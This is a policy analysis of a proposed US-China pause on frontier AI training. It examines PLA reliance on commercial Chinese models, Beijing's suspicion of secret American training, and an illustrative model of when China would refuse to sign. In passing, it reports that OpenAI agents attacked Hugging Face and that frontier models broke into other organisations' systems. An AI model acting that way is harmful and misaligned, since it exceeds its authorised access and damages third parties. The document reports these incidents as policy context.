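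The Lancaster sample has limits. People who write articles about intelligent warfare tend to believe in it, and those who want more money for research have a reason to stress how far behind the PLA is. The explicit claims of slow progress that the study quotes come from one 2021 article. The sample ends in 2022, before the PLA had DeepSeek, and none of the articles represents the military's official position.

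CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reviews 59 Chinese articles from 2020 to 2022. Many of the writers worried that the PLA was behind the US military in developing and fielding AI, but they still saw the technology as a chance to catch up with the United States or overtake it.

Cheung and Lau summarise the more specific concerns PLA researchers have developed from using DeepSeek's models. Experts at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy found R1 too large for small autonomous platforms. V3 suited them better but reasoned less well, and it sometimes gave unstable or dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Other researchers reported irregular delays, results they could not reproduce when networks were under stress, and tests too small to prove much. Several of these problems would remain even if the PLA had a much smarter model.

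In December 2025, the Pentagon concluded in its annual assessment, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), that China had been catching up with the United States in generative AI, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the Pentagon also thought limits on advanced chips had held back China's AI industry, although smugglers had probably helped companies such as DeepSeek and Huawei get American chips for projects of possible military significance.

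Erickson (2025) notes in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* that the Pentagon's analysts also described widespread removals of Chinese generals and admirals. The removals may make it harder to introduce new systems, since officers who fear for their careers have little reason to take risks with new technology. But they could help in the longer run if they reduce corruption in procurement.

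### Why a civilian-only pause would reach the PLA

For decades Chinese leaders have wanted the armed forces to make better use of civilian technology. The military-civil fusion policy, which dates from 2007 and became a priority under Xi, opened more defence contracts to private companies and universities. Officials now use the name less often in public, but the aims have stayed the same, according to McFaul and colleagues.

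Their contract data show that the military now buys AI from a mix of suppliers. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two AI-related contracts, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts, more than the state-owned enterprises or the research institutions. The state-owned groups won larger contracts and earned $242.9 million, about 63% of the known value. Eleven of the 15 most successful suppliers were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with ties to the defence sector.

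A civilian-only pause would bind DeepSeek and Alibaba but not the PLA's own institutes. It probably wouldn't bind the state-owned arms makers either, at least in their defence work. Universities would be harder to place under a rule that divided institutions into civilian and military. The seven known as the Seven Sons of National Defence won 114 of the AI contracts and work closely with the PLA, but a civilian ministry oversees them.

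The exempt institutions would gain little from their exemption at first, because they do not appear to train the best models. As far as McFaul and Bresnick know, China's most capable models are developed by commercial laboratories, not the government. If those laboratories stopped training new models, the PLA would receive no successors to the DeepSeek and Qwen models it now uses. It could keep and modify the existing ones, but it would have to build the next generation itself or have companies build it under a military exemption.

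Adapting an existing model takes far less computation than training a new one. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or word fragment), so adapting a 70-billion-parameter model to a billion tokens of military documents would take about 4 × 10^20 FLOP. The 16 H100s that the PLA laboratory wanted could do this in about seven hours, and the run would be far too small to need approval under the strict draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The same chips would need about eight years to repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1, which companies have already surpassed.

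The PLA may have far more computing power than one laboratory's request suggests. Its National University of Defense Technology designed the Tianhe supercomputers, which were among the fastest in the world in the 2010s. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, but could not tell how much of it the PLA had obtained. Even with enough chips, the PLA would probably face the same shortage of experienced engineers as a US agency.

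A pause that also covered American companies would cut off a less direct source of AI progress for the PLA. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers have reportedly trained their models on the answers of American ones, a technique called distillation. If no stronger American models appeared, Chinese developers, including any that worked for the PLA, would have nothing better to distill than the models already available.

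### How much a freeze would hurt

Analysts disagree about whether the PLA needs better general-purpose models. Some expect its gains to come from data, from connecting its systems and from models it already has, so a pause on frontier training would set it back little. Others expect success in cyber operations, planning and weapons research to depend on frontier models, so a pause would set it back a great deal. Each view is convincing for some functions and weak for others. Nobody has measured how much a pause would set the PLA back, so the last column of this table gives rough judgements.

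| Function | What PLA units or engineers have sought or used | Main obstacle today | Likely cost of a freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing and data fusion | Submarine detection, satellite image analysis, ship tracking | Sensors, labelled data, links between systems | Low |
| Unmanned swarms | Control of more than 80 aircraft at once | Communications, computing on board, testing | Low at first |
| Influence operations | Deepfakes, analysis of online audiences | Reaching and understanding the audience | Low to moderate |
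| Command decisions | Forecasts of events, planning aids | Reliability, live data, officers' trust | Moderate |
| Cyber operations | Automated attack and penetration | The model's skill at finding and using flaws | High |
| Weapons research | Aircraft design, modelling of sensor signatures | Engineering data and test facilities | Low now, perhaps high later |

The argument that a pause would do little harm to the PLA is strongest for sensing. A program that recognizes a submarine's sound or a ship's outline does not need to write essays or code, so engineers can train it with a small fraction of the computing that a frontier model takes. Its quality depends mostly on the recordings or images used to train it. A limit on frontier training runs would hardly affect this work. Better sensors and more data from Chinese patrols would help the PLA more than a new version of DeepSeek.

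The same reasoning applies to swarms, for now. A drone must react in fractions of a second, often while the enemy jams its link to its operators, and it can carry only a small computer. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes the unmanned ground vehicles, underwater drones and combat aircraft that fly beside piloted jets, all of which the PLA displayed at its September 2025 military parade. Making such machines work together mainly takes engineering and testing. Larger models might later help plan a swarm's mission or train the smaller models on board.

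China's general approach to AI also suggests that it could bear a freeze. Lu Chuanying, another contributor to the Tsinghua essays, contrasts an American path that concentrates on ever stronger models with a Chinese path that spreads AI through the economy and government. A country on the second path could keep improving its applications during a pause. However, Lu was writing about the whole economy rather than the PLA, and he counts the unpredictable timing of breakthroughs among the second path's weaknesses. Chinese companies are still trying to build frontier models, so the country has not given up on the first path.

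McFaul and Bresnick argue the opposite, that anything that slows China's leading laboratories will also slow the PLA, because the PLA uses their models. Their evidence shows that the PLA wants these models, but not that better models have improved the PLA's performance or that worse ones have hurt it. They were also arguing for tighter chip controls, which are justified partly on the grounds that frontier models have military value. Their argument still deserves weight, because a military with access to better models would probably use them.

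Their case is strongest for cyber operations. An attacker needs to find a flaw that the defenders have missed, and a slightly better model may find flaws that an older one never would. Better data and better links between systems cannot fully make up for this. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into other organisations' systems, which showed that frontier models can already do some of this work. A frozen model would also become less useful to attackers over time, since defenders could use it to find and repair the same flaws.

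The effect of a pause on planning and command is harder to judge. If DeepSeek assigns targets too aggressively because it reasons badly, a stronger model might solve the problem, and a pause would leave the PLA with an unreliable assistant. If the cause is a lack of realistic combat data, a stronger model could make the same mistake more persuasively. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little data on how its own forces behave in combat, and general training will not supply it. Commanders could also get more out of existing models by checking their advice against simulations, which a pause would allow.

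Weapons research is the most uncertain. According to Cheung and Lau, a senior engineer who worked on China's J-15 and J-35 fighters said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek, and he praised its potential for aeronautical research. The model was then an aid to experienced engineers, who could continue without it. If future models could do months of research by themselves, a country without them would fall behind in many kinds of weapons at once. A pause would prevent both China and the United States from getting such models if both kept to it.

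The public record also probably understates the functions for which frontier models matter most. Offensive cyber units and nuclear weapons designers have little reason to post their needs on an open procurement site. The thousands of published requests are good evidence that much of the PLA's everyday AI work would continue during a pause, but weak evidence about the secret work that Chinese leaders might value more.

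The effect on the PLA would also depend on how long the pause lasted. For the first year or two, the PLA would be busy putting existing models into use, and problems with data, testing and trust would probably hold it back more than the age of the models. As those problems eased, the models would become the limit. By then Chinese leaders would also find the loss harder to estimate, because they would be comparing existing models with ones that nobody had built.

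## Why Beijing would suspect the United States of training in secret

If China agreed to a pause, its government would have to judge whether the United States had really stopped training. No Chinese official or scholar appears to have said publicly that US agencies would keep training in secret, but Chinese officials often say publicly that Americans use AI safety as a reason to hold China back. The fear of secret training is an inference from that complaint and from Chinese accusations against the US military and intelligence agencies.

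Beijing made the complaint most plainly in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower AI development.

### A slowdown designed to keep the American lead

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "while taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance".

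Amodei was worried because AI had begun to help build its successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He thought an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, and that developers could gain the time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

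Amodei believes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, so he wanted to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" (TechRadar, *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*). His reasons were partly military. In a passage quoted in Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), he warns that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party could use a lead to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

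*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei urged Washington to protect the American lead by keeping advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines out of China and acting against smuggling and the remote use of data centres abroad. He also wanted a crackdown on distillation and better protection against the theft of model parameters. If the United States did all this well, he expected China to progress more slowly and the American lead to grow significantly within three to five years. Chinese journalists picked out that prediction, which appears in People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

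In an essay, Amodei set out four levels of coordination with China, rising from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express. He thought an agreement on a global pause was unlikely. The columnist counted three paragraphs in the essay about chips and one sentence about sharing incident data with Beijing.

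In a 2026 paper on who will lead in AI in 2028, Anthropic argued that by stopping distillation and the evasion of export controls, the United States and its allies might "lock in a 12-24 month lead in frontier capabilities", roughly two to three times the present gap of about seven months. The company said it supports engaging Chinese experts on safety and that such a lead would help those efforts. A Chinese official could easily take this as an invitation to negotiate from further behind.

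In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He praised the new US–Chinese channel for AI incidents and restated his third step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". So one of the best-known American advocates of slowing down opposes a full pause and wants China to be further behind during the slowdown.

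### The replies from Beijing

The first Chinese response came the next day in an editorial in the Global Times, a state tabloid run by the Communist Party's main newspaper, the People's Daily. The editorial called the essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and a "Cold War playbook" for AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development*. It also objected that Amodei wanted to "strangle" Chinese development first and negotiate a slowdown with Beijing afterwards, according to the Spanish summary in ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU.* (2026).

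The charge about sequence matters most for a pause, because a country that stops after its rival has widened the gap stops in a worse position than it holds today. The editorial also accused Amodei of trying to shut China out of global AI governance, which it argued would raise the risk of losing control of AI, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. At least in public, the newspaper accepted that loss of control was a real danger and objected to the terms on which Amodei proposed to deal with it.

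Other Chinese critics doubted the danger itself. Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics at a Shenzhen research institute and once worked with Amodei, told the Global Times that technology companies gain from making AI look more powerful and dangerous than it is. A company that seems to decide the fate of nations becomes "strategic infrastructure", he said, and its valuation rises. Chinese leaders who agreed with Liu would care less whether Americans might cheat on a pause, because they would see little need for one.

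Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was milder. He did not accuse the US government of bad faith, but said on 14 September that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance.

Reports conflict on what prompted the Commerce Ministry's criticism. Stan writes that the ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" and treated a private blog post as though it were White House policy. The Los Angeles Times carried an Associated Press report that the ministry was responding to a US government advisory about distillation and accused Washington of seeking a monopoly. Both accounts describe the same complaint about American motives, but only Stan's connects it to the proposed slowdown.

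An article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, came out in the magazine *China Cyberspace* on the same Sunday as the editorial. Because he was writing for a magazine and Amodei's essay was only one day old, he was probably not replying to it, which makes the article useful as separate evidence. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Chen accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere, and takes this as a reference to the United States. TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi. "Sianie strachu"*, a Polish report, says he names Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as models that people already use as weapons.

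Chen's views matter more here than a newspaper's because his ministry runs much of China's foreign intelligence and counter-intelligence work. If China joined a pause, the ministry would probably help judge whether the United States was keeping its word. Chen already describes American commercial models as weapons, so he seems unlikely to accept a halt to civilian work as sufficient proof that it was.

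State media are an imperfect guide to what Chinese leaders believe. ABC Color points out that Beijing answers criticism of its military spending in much the same way, by denying that it poses a threat and accusing Washington of holding it back. China also wants American chips, and complaining about containment serves that aim whether or not its leaders feel threatened. Still, the editorial did not need to exaggerate its central claim, because Amodei had said openly that he wanted to slow China down and widen the lead.

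Amodei was not speaking for the US government, and President Trump rejected his call for a slowdown. TVN24 reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk endorsed the essay in general terms without taking up its proposals on China. But Washington was already restricting chip sales before Amodei wrote it, and in November the Commerce Department tightened the rules on chips that Chinese customers rent abroad, much as he had asked. Beijing could reasonably see his proposals aimed at China as closer to official policy than those aimed at American companies.

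Some distrust also comes from Chinese engineers, who have no official line to defend. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a widely shared personal post that Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published the day after the essay appeared. Liu expected AI to match his own specialist programming within a year, and he saw no point in holding back because he thought other companies would build the same models anyway. He wanted the best AI to be open and cheap for everyone, and wrote, "I don't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to do that." The post is one person's opinion, and Liu was worried about companies rather than the Pentagon, but it suggests that people whose cooperation a Chinese pause would need may share the suspicion.

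### Soldiers, hackers and chips

On 11 March 2026, while the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for refusing some military uses of Claude, the Chinese defence ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, warned against "the unrestricted application of AI by the military". According to Dawn, he also condemned using AI to violate other countries' sovereignty and letting algorithms decide who lives or dies. He said such choices could lead to technology running out of control, and that the world of the film *The Terminator* might one day come true.

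Jiang was talking about how armed forces use AI and made no claim about hidden training. The PLA wants many of the same capabilities, so his warning was partly rhetorical, but it shows that Chinese officials followed the dispute. If they concluded from it that the US government can force a company to serve the armed forces, they would put little trust in a company's promise to stop training.

Accusations of hacking bear more directly on secrecy. In September 2022 Chinese investigators accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of breaking into Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, one of the Seven Sons of National Defence, and stealing more than 140 gigabytes of data. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security said that the NSA had used 42 hacking tools against the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time. US officials confirmed neither accusation,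 and outsiders cannot check most of the evidence.

The best evidence that the United States hides major operations comes from its own documents. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked secret files in 2013. The following year, the New York Times and Der Spiegel used them to report that the NSA had broken into the servers of Huawei, China's largest maker of telecommunications equipment. The documents showed that the agency could run an operation against a major Chinese company for years before anyone outside found out. Training a frontier model takes far more people, chips and electricity than hacking a company, but a Chinese analyst could still take the Huawei case as proof that official American silence is little assurance that no secret program exists.

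On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a backdoor, a hidden feature that would let someone else track the chip or shut it down remotely. The H20 is a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China under US export controls. The regulator cited calls in Washington for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and nobody has published evidence that the H20 has one.

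China's worry about American chips had some basis. In May 2025 American legislators proposed a law that would make chip sellers verify where their products were, and Reuters reported in August that US officials had secretly put trackers into some shipments that they feared would end up in China. Beijing also had a commercial motive for objecting to the chips, since it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese ones. The dispute was about American access to Chinese computers, so it does not show what the United States would do in its own data centres. It matters for a pause mainly because some plans for checking on training rely on functions built into chips, and American companies design most advanced chips.

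The two governments have also refused to sign even mild rules for military AI. In February 2026, 85 countries sent representatives to the third international summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain. Only 35 signed its declaration of 20 principles, which included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing. Neither the United States nor China signed. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would like limits but fears being the only one to obey them.

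The declaration was not binding and did not mention limits on training, so refusing to endorse it is weak evidence of either country's plans. China also refused, and it cannot hold the American refusal against the United States without explaining its own. The change in the American position may worry Beijing more. Washington endorsed the documents from the first two summits, in 2023 and 2024, while China endorsed only the first. By 2026 the US government had become less willing to accept even voluntary principles, and a foreign government might well ask why Washington would accept binding limits on something it values more.

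### From containment to secret training

Chinese leaders who believe that Washington wants to contain China would expect secret training only if they also thought that the Americans valued a larger lead more than the treaty and that US agencies could hide the work. The United States can protect its lead without cheating, through export controls and its larger stock of chips, and a pause that froze the gap would protect it too.

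American leaders have given Beijing reasons to believe that a lead in AI would be decisive. Trump says that whoever wins in AI wins. Bessent has said, according to ABC Color, that "nothing else will matter" if China takes the lead. Amodei argues that a Chinese lead could bring military domination. His reasoning isn't specific to China, so a Chinese planner who accepted it would conclude that an American lead could let the United States dominate China. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants, and suggests that Beijing could conclude it has limited time to act. If the advantage is that large, Beijing would have reason to doubt an American promise not to pursue it.

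The second belief rests mostly on the record of US intelligence agencies. Amodei's plan would do little to weaken it. His evaluators would work inside frontier AI companies and help outsiders check what those companies do, but they would not see a model that a government agency trained on its own computers. He also discusses the problem of verifying compliance by authoritarian governments, but a Chinese negotiator would want the same checks on the American government.

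The public Chinese statement that comes closest to expressing a fear of cheating is a demand, made on state television before the September talks, for proof that any rules would also bind US companies. Even that demand concerned companies and equal treatment. The lack of an explicit accusation does not show that Chinese leaders trust the United States. No pause exists, so officials have had little reason to discuss how someone might break it, and intelligence assessments would be secret.

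Beijing might not hold this fear strongly. Chinese analysts can see that US agencies buy their best models from companies, and that American AI employees talk to journalists and sign public letters, so they may think a large secret project would leak. But governments have held on to such suspicions without good evidence. Soviet officials wrongly believed that the United States had kept a secret biological weapons programme after renouncing such weapons.

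### Chinese scholars who want cooperation

Many Chinese specialists, including some of Amodei's critics, want the two countries to work together on AI safety. Xiao Qian, vice dean of an institute for international AI governance at Tsinghua University, told the Global Times that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese open models. Yet much of her institute's work involves looking for common ground with foreign researchers. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at another Tsinghua institute, the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), also favours dialogue with Washington.

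CISS has discussed military AI with Americans since 2019, in unofficial meetings with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Participants have worked on a shared glossary of AI terms, because officials who define a term differently can easily suspect each other of breaking an agreement. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who led the Chinese side, said in Paris in February 2025 that the worsening US-China relationship was making it harder to manage AI's risks.

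These scholars and American hawks disagree more about export controls than about AI. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told the Global Times that Amodei contradicts himself by asking for both China's cooperation and measures to slow China down. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, a US institution, raises a question that Beijing is bound to ask. If the United States wants help with frontier safety while it restricts China's access to computing, she says in the Los Angeles Times, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Amodei would answer that the restrictions provide the time that makes a slowdown possible. This reasoning makes sense for the country in the lead but offers China, which is behind, no benefit.

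Beijing has also made it harder to build the regular contact that trust in a pause would depend on. At the first formal US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, Chinese officials protested against US technology restrictions. Two months later, China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control over an unrelated dispute about American weapons sales to Taiwan.

### American claims that China would cheat

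In Washington, the suspicion is directed at China. Analysts at the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia research group that favours strong US nuclear forces, argue that China would break an agreement that the United States would keep. Bessent has said flatly that the Chinese would not pause. Amodei told CBS News in September that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down, according to NDTV.

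American officials say China has broken several promises. In 2015 Xi Jinping said that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, and the PLA later put missiles there. That year he and President Barack Obama also agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking, and US officials later accused China of breaking that agreement. In February 2026 a senior State Department official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test in June 2020. China denied it, and the international body that monitors for nuclear tests could not confirm the test from its data.

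In September 2026 the FBI, the NSA and the US cyber defence agency warned that Chinese developers were making "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models through distillation. China's Commerce Ministry replied that distillation is common practice in the industry. Smugglers have also brought restricted American chips into China. These cases show that Chinese companies will get around American rules, though neither distillation nor buying smuggled chips breaks a promise the Chinese government made.

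The structural argument is stronger. A secret Chinese programme would be harder to expose than an American one, at least while the American work stays in companies. The Communist Party controls the courts and the press and can put pressure on any Chinese company, so a Chinese whistleblower would have nowhere safe to go at home, while an American one could approach a journalist, a member of Congress or a judge. The difference shrinks inside a classified programme, where staff who talk can go to prison. The NSA kept its largest surveillance programmes hidden for years until Snowden leaked the documents.

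Americans who fear Chinese cheating could argue that it matters even though China would start from behind, because China could catch up unnoticed while the United States stood still.

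## How an exemption or a suspicion raises the price of a pause for China

Even a pause that both countries kept would put China at a disadvantage, because it would freeze the US lead at its present size. If US agencies kept training, the lead would grow while China stood still. A simple model gives a sense of how much, and of how strongly Beijing would have to suspect cheating before it refused to sign. The model is only illustrative, because most of its inputs are guesses that nobody has checked by measurement.

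### The extra American lead

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| g | Yearly progress of the frontier when nobody pauses | 15 index points |
| r | Share of that progress a government-only programme can sustain | 0.5 |
| T | Length of the pause | 2 years |
| p | Probability China gives to such a programme | Varies |
| d | Chance that China detects it | Varies |
| t | Time from the programme's start until China has detected it and responded | Varies |

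Expected extra US lead = p × r × g × [(1 − d) × T + d × t]

A programme runs for the whole pause, T, if China never detects it, and only for t if China does. The brackets contain the average of these two times, weighted by the chance of detection. Multiplying by r × g converts this average from years into index points, and multiplying by p accounts for the chance that there is no programme.

The points are on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so 15 is a round figure. Fifteen points is about the difference between OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from June 2026. At this rate, a seven-month lead is worth about 9 points. Seven months is an average, and Epoch AI finds that the gap has ranged from four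 to 14 months since 2023.

The value of r is the weakest input, though an assumption in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives it some basis. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause between a leading and a following country and assumes that quadrupling the computing used for research only doubles the pace of progress. On that assumption, a US programme with a quarter of the companies' research computing would advance at half their pace if its staff and methods were as good.

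| Case | p | d | t | Expected extra lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open military exemption | 1 | 0 | Not applicable | 15 points |
| Suspicion, no detection | 0.3 | 0 | Not applicable | 4.5 points |
| Suspicion, likely detection, quick response | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3 months | 1.35 points |
| The same, after 4 months' notice | 0.3 | 0.8 | 7 months | 1.95 points |
| The same, after 12 months' notice | 0.3 | 0.8 | 15 months | 3.15 points |

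Under an open exemption, China might know all about the American programme but would have no right to respond, so detection would change nothing and d is 0. The American lead would grow from 9 points to 24, or about 19 months of progress at full speed. Anthropic hoped that stricter export controls would secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and an exemption could produce one of that size during a pause.

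A suspected programme is a smaller disadvantage to China than an exemption, because the programme might not exist. The figure of 0.3 is only an example, and Beijing's real estimate might not follow the evidence closely. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that US rivals may wrongly believe that American AI companies and the government are closely linked. They cite research on Chinese military writers, who treated DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power after its AlphaGo program beat the best human Go players.

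The last two rows of the table show that a treaty's exit clause can matter almost as much as its inspectors. If China had to give notice before it resumed training, a secret US programme could continue during the notice period. Finke recommends four months' notice, roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre, while the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires 12 months. With 12 months' notice, the expected loss is more than twice what it is with an immediate response, even though China is just as likely to detect the programme.

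### When both armed forces are exempt

Exempting both countries' armed forces would favour the United States, even though it sounds fair. If a Chinese military programme could sustain 0.2 of normal frontier progress and the American one 0.5, then over two years the American programme would gain 15 points and the Chinese one 6. The US lead would grow by 9 points, doubling to about 18, or more than 14 months of normal progress.

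The example assumes that the US programme would be faster because it would have more chips, money and laboratories. By Gan's rule, the PLA would need about 4% of the computing that American companies use for research to progress at a fifth of the normal pace. The US programme would need 25%, about six times as much. According to ciw.news' *China closes the AI model gap* (2026), a summary of Stanford University's annual AI Index, private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. The ratio for total investment is smaller, because Chinese state funds also invest heavily.

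China would also lose access to American ideas, because a classified American programme would publish no papers and offer no model to distill. China would learn from it only by spying. In Gan's main example, a country six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and its own research runs at 13% of the leader's pace. These numbers follow from assumptions about the lead and the catch-up time, so they do not measure China's dependence, but they suggest that 0.2 may be too high for the PLA.

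The lead would stay at 9 points only if the Chinese programme matched the American one. China could try to match it by moving engineers and chips from its companies to the PLA, but the United States could do the same with more of both.

Exempt programmes would also keep teams, code and large clusters ready for use. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) judges the stability of an AI agreement by how much the first country to break it would improve its chance of winning the race. By that measure, a mutual exemption would make an agreement less stable, because a government with a working programme could expand it within weeks, and the country with more idle commercial chips could expand the most.

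### What happens to the safety benefit

China would presumably sign a pause to lower the risk that someone would lose control of a very capable model. A US programme that kept training models would preserve part of that risk, so China would give up more for a less valuable pause.

The Center for American Progress thinks that Chinese leaders trust themselves to manage their own laboratories and worry more about an American company rushing out an uncontrollable model. If this American think tank's inference is right, an exemption for US agencies would leave in place much of the danger that Beijing most wants to remove. Secrecy could make the danger worse, since fewer outsiders could check the work or warn others about a failure.

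Any estimate of how much of the pause's benefit would survive is a guess. In the numerical example Gan uses, the chance of catastrophe is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one keeps training and 40% if both race. One country's programme removes a third of the safety gain from a joint pause. A programme at half the normal pace might plausibly remove half as much, because frontier AI would still reach each dangerous level, but later.

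### The point at which China would refuse

To find the point at which China would refuse a pause, let B be the value to China of a pause that both sides keep. B is the largest extra US lead, in the same index points, that Beijing would accept in return for that pause. It accounts for the pause's other disadvantages to China, including staying second.

If a US programme runs undetected for two years, China loses 15 points of relative position and half of B. Signing is worthwhile as long as B is larger than p × (15 + 0.5 × B). China therefore refuses when

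p > B ÷ (15 + 0.5 × B)

The table gives this threshold for three values of B. It also shows what happens if China has an 80% chance of detecting the programme and responding within three months. The third column assumes that the United States then stops and the pause continues. The last column assumes that China instead resumes its own training, the pause collapses, and the whole safety benefit is lost.

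| Value of a kept pause to China (B) | No detection | Detection, and the US stops | Detection, and China resumes training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.29 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| 10 points | 0.50 | Never refuses | 0.74 |
| 20 points | 0.80 | Never refuses | 0.89 |

If a pause that both sides keep is worth 5 points to China, China would refuse to sign once it put the probability of US cheating at 0.3. If the pause is worth 10 points, that threshold rises to 0.5. China would lose the pause's safety benefit if the US cheated, and ignoring that loss would raise the second threshold to 0.67, making China look much more tolerant of suspicion. The error grows with the value of the pause, because a government that cares more about safety has more to lose.

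An open exemption sets p at 1, and China would accept a pause on those terms only if B were above 30 points, more than three times the present US lead. If both armed forces were exempt, B would have to exceed 18 points, even assuming that the Chinese programme, which would train behind the frontier, added no danger of its own.

The two right-hand columns differ because catching a violation protects China's relative position but may not save the pause. If China can respond only by resuming its own training, both countries are racing again. Good detection is much more useful if the agreement has a way to make the offender stop.

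China's threat to resume training also has to be believable. If B were above 30, China would rather keep pausing while the Americans trained than return to a race, and Washington could count on that. Gan finds the same problem when the danger from a race is very high, because a country that discovers a breach then prefers to wait, so the risk of detection doesn't deter breaches.

No Chinese source gives a value for B. The Center for American Progress argues that the two governments need shared self-interest, not trust, to discuss slowing down. In this model, that is true only if B is large. If B is below 30 points, trust and self-interest can partly replace each other, and a government that doubted the danger of AI would need a great deal of trust.

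In Gan's example, a country scores 2.5 if both countries pause, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Gan does not include a country that suspects its partner, but the same scores allow a rough estimate of how suspicion affects the choice. Suppose a country thinks there is a probability p that its partner will secretly advance, and it cannot detect this. Signing is then worth 2.5 × (1 − p) + 0.6 × p, which is less than the 1.0 from racing if p exceeds 0.79.

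In the example, inspections cost each country more than half of what it gains from cooperating. This lowers the threshold to about 0.36 at the start of the pause and to below 0.03 by month 18, when both countries are spending almost their entire gain on inspections. Monitoring should also make cheating less likely, so p might fall too, but a country that remained suspicious would have little reason to stay. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also raises the question of whether states would accept the level of monitoring that a verifiable moratorium requires.

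Imperfect inspections can still discourage cheating. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of detection in time is enough at the start, because a country caught cheating ends up in a race that is worse than the pause. But a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time, so a 32% chance of detection would not do much to reassure Chinese planners who were unsure how American leaders weighed the gamble.

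### Where the model could mislead

The index measures general ability on tests, but military power depends on much else. A fifteen-point difference would matter far more in cyber operations than in submarine detection. A secret programme might also use post-training to make one AI model very good at finding software flaws, rather than to improve its general ability. The model's score might hardly change, so an analysis based on the index would miss the gain.

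Even the size of a lead in a particular skill is hard to judge. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models on key tests. In Epoch's data from 1 September, Kimi K3 was about 5 points behind Claude Fable 5. If the lead is now 5 points, an open exemption for the United States would quadruple it.

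A small programme may stall because it lacks experienced engineers and has to rebuild the companies' tools. This could hold r down to 0.1, in which case an open exemption would add only 3 points to the lead in two years. If the government took over the companies' staff and chips, r could approach 1 and the lead would grow by 30 points.

A single value of r hides this difference. If Chinese planners saw a 25% chance of a small programme (r = 0.1) and a 5% chance of a full-scale one (r = 1), the expected extra lead without detection would be 2.25 points. Two-thirds of that would come from the full-scale programme, even though it is only one-fifth as likely. Beijing would be most afraid of the full-scale programme, which would also use the most chips, electricity and people.

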